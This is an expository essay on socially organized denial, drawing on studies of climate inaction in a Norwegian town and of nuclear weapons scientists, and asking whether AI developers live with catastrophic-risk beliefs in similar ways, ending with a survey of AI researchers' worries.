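# How AI developers and other technical communities live with the catastrophic risks of their own work

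## What is socially organized denial?

Many people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say the technology could cause human extinction, and they keep building it. Sociologists have studied a similar pattern in other settings and call it socially organized denial. Members of a group know and accept a disturbing fact, but help one another live as if it had no implications for what they do. The idea grew out of research on atrocities, family secrets and climate change.

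Applying the idea of socially organized denial to AI developers requires a few industry terms. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, while safety research aims to make them less dangerous, and frontier labs do both. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Developers also compare their p(doom), which is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Socially organized denial might help explain how an engineer with a p(doom) of 10% can spend the working day on capabilities research.

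### Three forms of denial

In *States of Denial*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen (2001) sorted denials by what a person denies. He grew up in South Africa under apartheid and later lived in Israel, and in both places he wondered how people could know about cruelty close by and carry on. Literal denial is the claim that something did not happen or is not true. In interpretive denial, a person accepts the facts but gives them a milder meaning, often by changing the word for them. In implicatory denial, a person accepts both the facts and their usual meaning but denies or plays down what would ordinarily follow: that they ought to be disturbed, that they bear some responsibility, and that they should do something.

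One of Cohen's own experiences illustrates all three. In 1990 he began a research project with an Israeli human rights organization on allegations that interrogators were torturing Palestinian detainees. Some people responded to the findings by flatly denying that torture had happened. Others said that something had happened but that it was not torture; Cohen lists "moderate physical pressure" among the phrases substituted for the word. The reaction of liberals puzzled him most. They believed the report and were uneasy about it, but soon they were saying that abuses came with the situation, that nobody could do anything until there was a political solution, and that they did not want to hear about it all the time. They did not dispute any of the facts, and by then newspapers had printed drawings of the methods.

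The same scheme fits AI. An engineer who knows the case for concern and still insists that no computer program could threaten humanity is in literal denial. Another might agree that AI systems could escape human control but call this a "reliability issue", which is interpretive denial. An engineer who sincerely puts p(doom) at 10%, but plans the next training run in the same mood and with the same priorities as a colleague who puts it at zero, is in implicatory denial.

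Cohen added two cautions to the scheme. First, anyone who accuses a person of denying knowledge must show that the person has it. Second, "there is nothing I can do" is sometimes true. A newspaper reader in London cannot stop a death squad in Colombia, and tackling a mugger may be foolish. He thought the case was different when people know what they can and should do, have the means to do it, and run no risk. Few real situations are free of risk, so an observer has to judge how much a person would risk by responding honestly.

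### What makes denial social

A person can do all of this alone, and psychologists since Freud have mostly studied denial as an individual's defence against guilt or anxiety. Cohen observed that institutions also develop what he called micro-cultures of denial, without any official instruction. Members learn to keep quiet about matters that would damage the group's self-image, and people at one level of an organization avoid finding out what happens at another.

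In *The Elephant in the Room*, Eviatar Zerubavel (2006) explains how groups maintain such denial through a conspiracy of silence, in which members tacitly agree to ignore in public something that each of them knows in private. His model is the story of the emperor's new clothes. Every courtier can see that the emperor is naked, but each praises the cloth for fear of what the others would think.

People learn such silences young. A girl who never hears anyone at home mention her father's drinking learns that she is not supposed to notice it. Adults learn similar habits when they enter a profession. Zerubavel recalls visiting a seminar as a graduate student and watching a small group of people interact in a laboratory. Most of the other students took notes on who had power over whom, while he mainly recorded how people arranged themselves in the room and how they performed for one another.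 He attributed the difference to their teachers. Experimental scientists similarly learn to strip a problem of its context, while detectives learn to look everywhere. These unwritten rules about what is appropriate to notice and discuss, and when, are called norms of attention. Most are harmless, and many are useful because nobody could finish technical work while attending to everything that bears on it.

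According to Zerubavel, the pressure to keep quiet also grows as more people take part and as the silence lasts longer, and it grows further when the group denies that it is avoiding anything. He once gave a talk on the subject to an audience that included a dozen or so of his departmental colleagues, and only two of them mentioned it to him later. Zerubavel (2007) explains in *Don't Rock the Boat*, an excerpt from the same book, that silence protects the whole group's face, so members often denounce a person who breaks it as a traitor instead of just finding them tactless.

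Socially organized denial also depends on how people manage their feelings, because it would not last if everyone were visibly alarmed. Arlie Hochschild's *The Managed Heart* (1983) describes how people try to bring their feelings into line with "feeling rules", the standards for what they think they ought to feel. They may adjust only their outward expression, which she called surface acting, or try to call up or suppress the feeling itself, which she called deep acting. She called this effort emotion work or emotion management, and followed it from private life into paid work, particularly among flight attendants, who had to be warm, and bill collectors, who had to be harsh. In a group that treats calm as a mark of competence, a frightened member may come to see the fear as a personal failing and try to manage it instead of addressing its cause.

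### A warm winter in Bygdaby

The American sociologist Kari Norgaard conducted the fullest study of implicatory denial in a living community. *We Don't Really Want to Know* (Norgaard, 2006) reports her fieldwork from June 2000 to May 2001 in a rural Norwegian community of about 14,000 people, which she calls Bygdaby. She sat in on meetings of local political, volunteer and environmental groups, read local and national newspapers and watched regional television. She also interviewed 21 women and 25 men for one to two hours each. The interviewees ranged from teenagers to people over sixty and came from six of the nine political parties active in the area.

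The winter of her stay was unusually warm. Temperatures in October, November and December were 4, 5 and 1.5 degrees Celsius above the thirty-year average, and the snow came about two months late. Crews worked around the clock for two weeks to make artificial snow so that the ski area could open on December 26, with a single run between bare rocks. About three dozen resort employees started their season late. The lake had once drawn ice fishermen by train from other parts of the country, but that winter the ice was so thin that a woman who walked on it fell through and drowned.

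Residents themselves connected the weather with global warming. They shook their heads about the weather in small talk and mentioned climate change by name, and in three months Norgaard counted 34 stories on the subject in the country's three largest newspapers. She met one person who was unconcerned and a couple who raised some doubts, but nobody who dismissed the issue as insignificant. Yet apart from the remarks about the weather, she found almost no response. The subject did not come up in the strategy meetings she attended, and the local newspaper did not discuss it. Mike Hulme, in *My 2011 'Climate Book of the Year'*, a 2026 retrospective on her book about the study, adds that residents did not write letters to the editor, press their politicians or cut down on fossil fuels.

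A teacher at the agricultural school told Norgaard, "We live in one way and we think in another." In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, an excerpt from the book, she calls this a double reality. She adapted the phrase from the psychiatrist Robert Lifton, who wrote about the double life of people who know that nuclear weapons could kill them at any moment.

#### The feelings that people avoided

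*Cognitive and Behavioral Challenges in Responding to Climate Change* (Norgaard, 2009), a background paper for the World Bank, describes four kinds of discomfort that the topic stirred up. One was an unusually deep fear, because the topic touched people's confidence that the world around them would go on. A father in his thirties said that in a hundred years it might no longer be possible to live on the earth. Another was helplessness, because the problem seemed to need the cooperation of many governments, which had so far failed to agree. A woman in her late sixties concluded that people must take it as it comes.

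Another discomfort was guilt. Eirik, a county employee, knew that he should fly and drive less, but he also wanted his wife and children to have the holidays that their friends had, and he thought that doing more would strain his relations with them. Acting on his guilt could therefore have threatened his family's place in the community, which helps to explain how a private feeling can support public silence. The last discomfort concerned identity, because Norwegians thought of themselves as humanitarian and close to nature, and their country's emissions record conflicted with that image.

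Feeling rules made matters worse, because local norms favoured toughness, optimism and staying in control. A resident who voiced fear or confusion would have broken those norms as well as spoiled the mood. Norgaard found that people coped by limiting how much they read or heard, by not thinking too far ahead, and by turning to something smaller that they could act on. Her companion article from 2006, *People want to protect themselves a little bit*, takes its title from this self-protection. One resident held his hands in front of his eyes as he spoke of it.

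#### The norms and the stories

Conversation followed rules too. Odd weather was an acceptable subject, but people found it hard to discuss the future of the climate, and parents found it hard to raise with their children. Global warming requires people to picture distant places and later decades, and norms of attention meant that residents seldom thought about either. Bygdaby was full of monuments and traditional dress, and Norgaard judged it more normal there to think about the community two hundred years ago than about its next twenty years. Attention was also local, so news from northern Norway felt nearer than news from Rome, which is about equally far away. One man compared his compatriots' attitude to pulling a woollen hat down over the shoulders.

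When the subject did come up, residents had stock stories ready. They said that the United States produced 25% of the world's greenhouse gases with 4% of its people, and that Norway was a little land that had been poor until quite recently. Norgaard argues that speakers chose which comparison to make, though she does not say that their statements were false. Norway looks tiny beside the United States in total emissions, but the two countries look much more alike in emissions per person.

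She gives most space to what she calls claims to virtue, in which people present an activity that adds to the harm as a remedy for it. The Norwegian government and the oil and gas companies argued that new gas plants would help the climate because gas is cleaner than coal. In 1996 a forum of the petroleum industry, the government and various interest groups argued that Norway should also produce more oil. Cutting production, they said, would raise the world price of oil and make coal more competitive, and Norwegian oil caused fewer emissions per unit produced than oil from elsewhere. Many AI developers reason similarly when they use the replacement argument, that if they do not build the technology, someone less careful will. Psychologists might class some of these stories as moral disengagement, Albert Bandura's name for the ways people switch off their own moral standards for a particular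 act.

Norway had tripled its oil and gas production in ten years, and its standard of living depended on the proceeds. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, it had promised to keep its greenhouse gas emissions within 1% of the 1990 level, but by 2001 its carbon dioxide emissions were 20% above that level. Norgaard argues that residents who did not talk seriously about the climate helped to keep this arrangement legitimate. She thinks they looked away because they cared and found the information too disturbing to take in fully, and she does not accuse them of greed. In *Living in Denial*, a review of Norgaard's book of the same name, Eloise Harding (2015) distinguishes this from political climate denial because the residents had many motives to deceive themselves but no interest in deceiving others.

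### Why lack of information does not explain it

The usual explanation for public inaction at the time, known as the information-deficit model, was that people did not know enough. Norgaard chose Norway partly because the model should fit poorly there, since Norwegians were highly educated, politically active and, with the Japanese, the world's keenest newspaper readers. Ignorance is also a poor explanation for why the share of Norwegians who were "very much worried" about global warming fell from 40% in 1989 to under 10% in 2001, as the scientific evidence grew stronger. And to grasp the essentials, a person needs to know only that carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases warm the planet and that burning coal and oil is the main source of the carbon dioxide.

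Norgaard cites similar survey findings from elsewhere, including 2008 work by the political scientist Paul Kellstedt and colleagues, in which better-informed respondents felt less responsible for global warming and less concerned about it. She also disputes three other explanations. If people did not care, their expressions of worry would be hard to explain. If they were too busy with more urgent needs, concern should be highest where the threat is closest, but the low-lying Netherlands came last in a 2007 international ranking of concern. And if Norwegians trusted the authorities to deal with the problem, they should have been hopeful, but in a 2001 survey 14% expected the environment to improve and 31% expected it to get worse.

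Norgaard does not claim that information is useless, and one of the studies she reviews supports the deficit model more than she allows. John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney (2007) found that graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology badly misunderstood how the climate responds to emissions. The students reasoned as though the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would drop soon after emissions did. In fact it keeps rising as long as emissions exceed removals, just as the water in a bathtub rises while the tap runs faster than the drain. Someone who makes this mistake can believe in climate change, worry about it and still see no reason to hurry. Norgaard asked residents whether they believed the climate was changing, whether it would affect them and what Norwegians ought to do. Their answers could easily have failed to reveal a mistake about timing, so some of what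 she observed may have been honest misjudgment.

### Objections to the study

The study covers one town in one winter, and Norgaard chose interviewees for their knowledge, their range of views and her rapport with them, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. Her best reply is that she picked a favourable place. If knowledge, money and civic habits were enough to produce a response, Norway should have produced one. She also saw residents use the same strategies on global poverty and human rights. *Implicatory denial* (Norgaard, 2017) refers to follow-up work in the United States, and Norgaard's publication list includes a 2013 article with Barbara Sutton on how people in Argentina and the United States avoided knowledge of human rights violations by the state. This makes it unlikely that Bygdaby was an anomaly. But the study has no comparison town where people were equally well informed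 and did act, so it is hard to tell which local norms contributed to inaction and which were incidental.

Denial is hard to infer from silence. Zerubavel concedes that avoiding a subject is difficult to distinguish from merely not talking about it. According to Cohen, silence can make people who care intensely look indifferent. Norgaard herself writes that it is impossible to prove that denial caused the inaction in Bygdaby. Instead of proof, she offers testimony from residents, who told her that people did not want to hear about environmental problems although they knew how serious they were, and that they had to make themselves sit down to think about the climate at all. This is better evidence than silence alone, though people answering a sociologist's questions may describe their avoidance more tidily than they would have unprompted.

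Some would say that powerlessness is a simpler explanation, since a town of 14,000 cannot change the climate and sensible people spend little time on what they cannot change. Norgaard reports good evidence for this view. In focus groups for the American Geophysical Union, participants cared deeply about global warming but hit what the researcher called brick walls and changed the subject. The researcher concluded that they doubted their ability to solve the problem far more than they doubted its existence. A survey by Jon Krosnick and colleagues similarly found that people stop paying attention once they realize there is no easy solution.

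Norgaard includes helplessness in her account as one of the feelings that denial keeps away. This is reasonable, but it makes denial and powerlessness hard to separate as explanations, since either would lead to a quiet town. The stock stories are some evidence of denial, because a person who is merely powerless has no need to believe that more Norwegian oil is good for the climate. But that story came from the government and the oil industry, which had more obvious motives for telling it, and the interviews do not show how many residents relied on it. It seems most likely that powerlessness accounts for much of the inaction in Bygdaby, and that denial helps to explain the discomfort, silence and excuses that went with it.

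Her discussion of the claims to virtue also has a gap. Whether extra Norwegian gas displaces coal is an economic question with an answer, but the criticism she quotes is about Norway's treaty obligations. A self-serving argument may still be sound, so its convenience is not enough to show that it is denial.

### What to look for in other groups

These studies suggest what an observer can check in any group that lives with a disturbing fact. The first is whether members know the fact, since people can't deny what they don't know. Members who know it should be able to say what it is and how serious it is when asked. The observer can then compare settings, to see whether a subject that members raise in private, or in jokes and small talk, disappears from the meetings where the group decides what to do. Members may also confess fear or guilt one at a time but treat those feelings as out of place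 in company. Other useful evidence includes which justifications members repeat in nearly the same words, whether those justifications are true, what happens to a member who presses the point, and what the group would lose if it drew the obvious conclusion. The last thing to check is Cohen's condition, that members could do something without sacrificing more than one could fairly ask of them.

Residents of an oil-rich country are in a different position from people who make a hazard themselves. A Bygdaby taxi driver could not have closed an oil well by selling the car in protest. Engineers at a frontier lab work directly on the technology they fear, understand it better than most of the public, and can object to their employer or resign. "There is nothing I can do" is therefore a weaker excuse for them, although competition between labs partly supports it. Norgaard stressed that warming would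 hurt poorer countries long before it seriously hurt Norway, whereas human extinction would include the engineers and their children. This gives the engineers a stronger motive both to stop and to avoid thinking about the danger. People in Bygdaby were also quiet about their problem, while AI developers often discuss theirs in public, so an observer has to examine what developers feel and do after they speak, not just whether they are silent.

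## How did nuclear weapons scientists live with their work?

Nuclear weapons scientists are the best-studied group of people who built something they knew could kill millions. The first worked on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that produced the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In the 1980s the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson lived among their successors in California, and the feminist scholar Carol Cohn spent a year with the civilian experts who worked out how the weapons might be used. Both opposed the arms race when they arrived, but they liked many of the people they met.

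### Leaving Los Alamos, and staying

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat was working in Liverpool in 1939 when he realized that nuclear fission might make a bomb possible. In a recollection quoted in The Independent, he wrote that his first reflex was to put the idea out of his mind, like a person ignoring the early symptoms of a fatal disease. But he kept fearing that someone else would build the bomb. He came to think the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one, and joined the British scientists at Los Alamos, the bomb design laboratory in New Mexico.

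In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalls General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. It was also becoming clear that the war in Europe would end before the bomb was ready. In a passage in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he worked on unhappily for a time in case the Germans found a shortcut. Toward the end of 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave. According to *Retrospective*, Holdren's tribute in *Science*, he was the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds at that point.

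Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany, and he wanted to know why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether their calculations would prove right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the first test. Others accepted that the bomb might save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to work against its further use once there was peace. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all of these people a minority with a social conscience. He thought the majority were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

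Putting the question off looks like implicatory denial, because the scientists accepted that they had a duty and then postponed it until it could no longer affect the outcome. The argument about Japan is different, since anyone who believed it had a moral reason to continue. Fear for one's career isn't denial either, because a person who admits to it knows what they are doing. Rotblat, who had left the project, was writing four decades later and relied partly on conversations from long after the war. He admitted that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

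When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily refuted it, and the chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was worry about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Colleagues who shared his doubts therefore could not learn that someone had acted on them. The intelligence chief ordered this silence, whereas Zerubavel's conspiracies of silence rest on tacit agreement.

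### The Chicago protests

Scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago objected more openly. On June 1, 1945, the committee advising President Truman on the bomb concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. *The Franck Report* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) recounts how the physicist James Franck responded by forming his own committee. Its seven members included the chemist Glenn Seaborg, the physicist Leo Szilard, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of its report.

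In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) asked the government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before considering its use against Japan. Their main argument was the danger of an arms race. They argued that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics, and that the country could not hope to monopolize the world's uranium. A larger stockpile would not bring safety either, because a rival who feared being outgunned might be tempted to strike first. The remaining option was international control, which would require the trust that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy. They expected other countries to overcome the American head start in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

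These scientists recognized the danger of their work. Franck and colleagues wrote that everyone familiar with the research lived with a vision of sudden destruction falling on American cities, and that scientists could no longer disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries. Yet they did not propose to stop building the bomb. One of their arguments for postponing its first use was that delay would lengthen the American lead. People can evidently recognize a danger, press their superiors about it and keep working, so an observer can't infer that someone is in denial just because they stay.

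Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. According to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*, the president's advisers met again on June 21 and reaffirmed that there was no alternative to using the bomb. Project officials blacked out some passages, which were still missing when the public first saw the report in 1946.

Szilard also tried to reach the president directly. In an early version of his petition, reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, he asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. It gathered 59 signatures in Chicago, but Szilard rewrote it to attract more support. He and 69 colleagues signed the final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). They accepted that the country might be forced to use the bomb if Japan learned the terms of surrender and refused them, but they asked Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities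 first. In a cover letter sent with a draft to colleagues at Los Alamos and elsewhere, Szilard noted that people condemned ordinary Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis, and he argued that the project's scientists would have less excuse for silence. Neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the museum page *Szilard Petition*.

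Scientists at Chicago protested more than those at Los Alamos. A likely reason is that Chicago had finished most of its work on the bomb by 1945, while Los Alamos was rushing toward the first test. The two laboratories had the same employer and similar secrecy rules, so those alone cannot explain the difference.

### Life at the Livermore laboratory

Gusterson had campaigned for a freeze on nuclear weapons before he became an anthropologist. In an interview, *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002), he recalls debating a weapons designer at a high school and being shocked to find that he liked the man. In 1987 he moved to Livermore, a small California town with one of the country's two nuclear weapons design laboratories. His book about it, *Nuclear Rites*, appeared in 1996.

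Gusterson had no security clearance, so the only part of the laboratory he could visit freely was the cafeteria. In a recorded talk, *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, he explains that he began with one designer, who told Gusterson his life story and referred him to five colleagues, who referred him to others. He shared three homes with laboratory employees, went to their churches and bars, and joined their basketball and baseball teams. By 2002 he had taped more than 100 interviews with weapons scientists, according to MIT News' *Nuclear weapons scientists' histories probed*.

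In *Nuclear Rites*, a review of the book, Yee (1998) points out that secrecy forced Gusterson to rely on interviews instead of watching people work. He heard what designers told him about their jobs, but not what they said to one another in meetings. Finding people through their friends may also have over-represented those who were comfortable with the work. As a partial safeguard, he printed 14 pages of comments from nine of the people he had studied, including activists and church leaders as well as laboratory staff.

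#### How recruits became weapons scientists

Gusterson found more liberals than conservatives among the weapons scientists, though he had expected right-wing Republicans. Some had protested against the Vietnam War, and about 70% of those he talked to were active Christians. Few said they had set out to design weapons. They had liked the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork and the equipment, and many wanted to avoid the grant proposals and tenure battles of a university career. A professor who had taught some of them said his kinder, gentler students went to the weapons laboratories and the ruthless ones became professors.

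People could also take up weapons work out of fear, as Rotblat had. McMaster University summarizes Gusterson's account of "Sylvia", a Japanese-American warhead designer whose aunt had witnessed the bombing of Hiroshima and suffered radiation sickness. Sylvia thought she had joined because big weapons frightened her and she wanted to see for herself what was going on.

Newcomers waited for a security clearance, which Gusterson treats as a rite of passage, and then served an apprenticeship under experienced designers until they won a nuclear test of their own. In a passage of *Nuclear Rites* reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, he argues that this training changed what people feared and enjoyed, as well as what they believed and how they talked. This resembles Hochschild's deep acting, though the scientists may not have experienced it as effort.

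#### Silence at home and at work

Designers could not discuss their projects with their families. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) describes a woman who found out what her husband worked on only by sitting in on his interview with Gusterson. Gusterson told the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott in a 2008 interview that wives called themselves "science widows". Scientists also learned to police their own behaviour, for instance by avoiding peace meetings that might look suspicious.

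Security rules did not stop colleagues with the same clearance from discussing whether their work was right. Yet in one interview after another, scientists told Gusterson he was lucky to have found someone who thought about the ethics of the job, because the others did not. Gusterson concluded that many of them did think about it but had no place to talk about it together. This is his most useful finding for the study of socially organized denial. People who keep an open secret suspect that others know it too, but each of these scientists took the others' silence for indifference.

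Some critics of the laboratories may have made the same mistake. Donald King, an administrator who resigned and joined the antinuclear movement, believed that most employees had never thought much about the morality of their work. Debra Rosenthal, who wrote about the laboratories at Los Alamos and Sandia, reported that people there never talked about it. The employees they described may have worried in private. But an anthropologist who asks about ethics invites people to present themselves as unusually thoughtful, so Gusterson may have heard about more private reflection than there was.

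Weapons scientists used jokes to bring up sore subjects. One hydrogen bomb designer came to a presentation by Gusterson in a loincloth and shook a goat's head with a rattle in it whenever he made a point. Gusterson took this as satire on the anthropologist and his "primitives". When the government halted nuclear testing in 1992, another scientist put a sign on his office door reading "Will work for food". Neither joke was about killing anyone, so they are better evidence of a close community under pressure than of people laughing off guilt.

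#### How a test produced a feeling of control

Nuclear tests were the laboratory's main product and the high point of a designer's career. A designer whose idea survived review might spend 18 months preparing the test, working up to 80 hours a week as the date approached. The team lowered the "device", which nobody called a bomb, into a deep hole in the Nevada desert, along with instruments that recorded the explosion in the instant before it vaporized them. In the control room, the scientists saw only needles flickering on their screens. Within a few hours, the ground usually collapsed into an enormous crater.

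Gusterson thinks these tests also eased designers' anxieties. A designer predicted what the weapon would do, saw the prediction come true and felt in control of it. Gusterson calls the test a "symbolic simulation" of deterrence, meaning that designers' confidence in the device spread to the political system that was supposed to keep anyone from using it. But a successful test showed only that the designers understood the physics, not how a president would behave in a crisis. Gusterson thinks this process happens at a deep unconscious level, where it is hard to check. He told Dreifus that the tests also gave designers feedback on their work, and that scientists like doing experiments.

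The most concrete evidence comes from three men who watched nuclear explosions before testing moved underground. One called what he saw impressive and interesting. Another found it stunning, but it gave him a heavy feeling and lasting misgivings. The third crouched in terror and urinated in his trousers, and he eventually stopped working on such weapons. Three accounts are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest it was easier to stay calm and technical about the weapons from a distance. Gusterson worries that younger designers, who see only computer simulations, may forget what the weapons do.

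#### Weapons that nobody would use

Most of the scientists believed that nuclear weapons kept the peace. One told Gusterson that it would be immoral to work on conventional weapons, because armies use those to kill people. Another was proud of having saved millions of lives by preventing a third world war. When Gusterson asked whether anyone would ever use the weapons they designed, the scientists said of course not. They gave the same answer when he asked whether they had nightmares.

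The scientists mostly trusted Western governments to keep nuclear weapons safely and did not trust countries such as Iran or North Korea to do so. Most people Gusterson met at the laboratories in the late 1980s and early 1990s did not know that the United States had promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to negotiate in good faith toward an end to the arms race. When one well-educated warhead designer flatly told Gusterson he was wrong about this, Gusterson mailed him a photocopy of the treaty.

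### Learning to talk about nuclear war

In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) studied defense intellectuals, who worked further from the weapons themselves than weapons scientists did. They were civilians, nearly all men, who moved between government, universities and think tanks and supplied the theory behind American nuclear strategy. Cohn attended a two-week summer workshop with 47 other college teachers in 1984, then spent a year at the university centre that had hosted it. She went to lectures, talked with analysts and interviewed graduate students at several points in their training.

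The vocabulary struck Cohn first. Analysts called dead civilians "collateral damage" and the destruction of cities "countervalue attacks". Submarine crews called the compartment that held their missiles "the Christmas tree farm". Everyone pronounced the official abbreviation for the president's planned flying command post "kneecap", with some derision, because few believed he would reach it in time. Cohn thought the derision was useful to them because being able to laugh at an idea let people keep working with it instead of rejecting it.

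Cohn does not think blunter words would have solved the problem, because the theory behind the language left people out. Her best example is an analysis of a world in which every missile carries one warhead and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one enemy missile in its silo. If each side has 1,000 missiles, an attacker who fires all of them destroys 500 and has none left, while the victim still has 500. The analyst she quotes concluded that the attacker ends up worse off, even though the victim's country has just suffered a thousand nuclear explosions and the attacker's is so far untouched. If each missile carried ten warheads, one missile could destroy five, which is why analysts thought such missiles tempted both sides to shoot first.

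The calculation has a humane use, as it gives a reason to prefer the less tempting kind of missile. But it is dangerous to mistake it for a full account of winning and losing. When Cohn raised moral or political questions, the analysts said these were separate questions outside their expertise, though they did not call them invalid. If she asked in plain English, they treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, and anyone who used the word "peace" sounded like an activist. The nearest expert term was "strategic stability", which referred to numbers and types of weapons.

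So she learned the language, and found that it was fun to speak and gave her a sense of control. The more conversations she joined, the less nuclear war frightened her. She could talk about the weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn. She once became so absorbed in a new strategic argument for promising never to use nuclear weapons first that it took her a day or two to realize she had stopped thinking about the moral argument. Other newcomers told her that the language had soon stopped bothering them too.

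Cohn attributes the change partly to the language, which is abstract and describes war from the position of the person launching the weapons. She accepts that part of the explanation is simpler, since learning hundreds of acronyms leaves little attention for anything else. She also doubts that strategic theory determined policy, and suspects that it more often justified decisions officials had made for other reasons.

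### Was it denial?

Robert Lifton, the psychiatrist from whom Norgaard adapted her idea of a double reality, regarded the belief that nobody would ever use nuclear weapons as a form of denial. If it was, it differed from implicatory denial, in which people accept that a catastrophe is likely but ignore what follows from that. The Livermore scientists thought the catastrophe would not happen, and someone who sincerely thinks that has no reason to worry about it. Their position was also defensible, since by the late 1980s the world had gone four decades without a nuclear attack.

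The scientists' certainty that the weapons would never be used is harder to defend. Deterrence works only if an enemy believes that the other side might use its weapons, so a designer who understood the theory should have found their use at least conceivable. Forty years without nuclear war could not justify saying "of course not", so something besides the evidence was probably keeping the scientists so calm.

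Gusterson and Cohn are the best evidence that a group can ease its members' fear. Gusterson told Dreifus that his bad dreams about nuclear war stopped during his research, as he absorbed the scientists' ease with the bomb. Cohn's fear faded within about a year. Neither of them designed weapons or earned a living from the arms race, and both had been afraid at first. The Cold War ended during Gusterson's research, which may have reassured him, but Cohn became calmer in the mid-1980s, when it was still going on. They may simply have got used to the subject, but even then their fear faded for reasons unrelated to the size of the danger.

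This is evidence that the designers managed their feelings, but it doesn't show that they deceived themselves. Gusterson argues that antinuclear activists shaped their emotions too, by cultivating the sense of vulnerability that designers suppressed. The reviewer for MIT Technology Review disagrees, because activists had told him they acted out of responsibility for the world they would leave behind, not fear of their own deaths. Either way, a person's fear or calm is a poor guide to whether they are right. Showing self-deception would require finding scientists who had reason to doubt deterrence and avoided thinking about it. Gusterson's interviews contain hints of this, such as the designer who was sure about a treaty he had not read, but ordinary ignorance could explain that.

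The psychologist Steven Kull interviewed nuclear strategists, and Cohn reads his results as showing that some of them knew at times that their models did not match the real world. They kept using the models because "other people", whom they could not name, believed in them. In *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, Gusterson recalls that Livermore's managers insisted in the 1980s that nobody could vouch for ageing weapons without exploding some. Only one scientist there, Ray Kidder, publicly disagreed. Within a decade, after the government had agreed to pay about $4.5 billion a year for lasers, supercomputers and other substitutes, the laboratory's staff had reached a consensus that they could do without tests. They may have honestly changed their minds because of the new machines. But the consensus matched the laboratory's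 interests both times, which is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of its confidence on other questions too.

### What could carry over to AI

Like nuclear weapons scientists, engineers in any field can become absorbed in a hard problem, postpone the moral question until after the next result, or wrongly assume that no one else is worried. Because a system passed a test, AI developers could also come to trust it on matters the test did not measure.

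The deterrence argument resembles the replacement argument, since both present building a dangerous thing as protection against someone worse. Rotblat's conduct suggests a way to tell whether a person means it. He joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and he left when he learned that Germany had abandoned its effort. A developer who relies on the replacement argument should likewise be able to say what would make it stop applying.

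However, the situation of AI developers differs greatly from that of weapons scientists. Weapons scientists worked for a government that decided whether to use what they made, so they could tell themselves that the responsibility lay with elected leaders. Frontier AI labs are private companies that largely choose what to build and sell. Secrecy also restricts AI developers less. Their companies have trade secrets, but security law does not stop employees from discussing extinction at work, at home or in public. Some openly compare themselves with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos.

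The products also differ in purpose. A nuclear weapon is meant to be dangerous, and under deterrence it succeeds if it is never used. AI companies want people to use their systems every day, so their developers cannot reassure themselves, as the Livermore designers did, that nobody will ever use what they build. Many of the developers' worst fears are about systems acting in ways nobody intended. In that respect they are more like the biologists who began recombining DNA in the 1970s, who also feared an accident with something they meant to be useful.

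## Do AI developers believe their work could be catastrophic?

AI developers can be in implicatory denial only if they believe their work could be catastrophic. In Bygdaby, Norgaard met almost nobody who doubted that the climate was changing. AI researchers disagree much more about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Surveys of them also seem to conflict. In one, 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry about AI, while in another more than half put the chance of such a disaster at 5% or higher.

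### What worries researchers most

The 3% figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a survey by a team at University College London (UCL). In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024, and it analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires. Respondents worked in 92 countries. Most (77%) were at universities or research organisations, and the rest were in industry or the public sector.

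The questionnaire included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%, less than hype (5.1%) or the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%). One respondent wrote that they were not at all worried about rogue superintelligence of the kind seen in films, but were worried about people using much stupider AI for their own benefit.

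The result depends somewhat on how the team defined its categories. It counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Adding them all together gives at most 12%. Some people who wrote about malicious use may have been thinking of mass death, for example from an engineered virus. Even on a generous count, most respondents had something more ordinary in mind.

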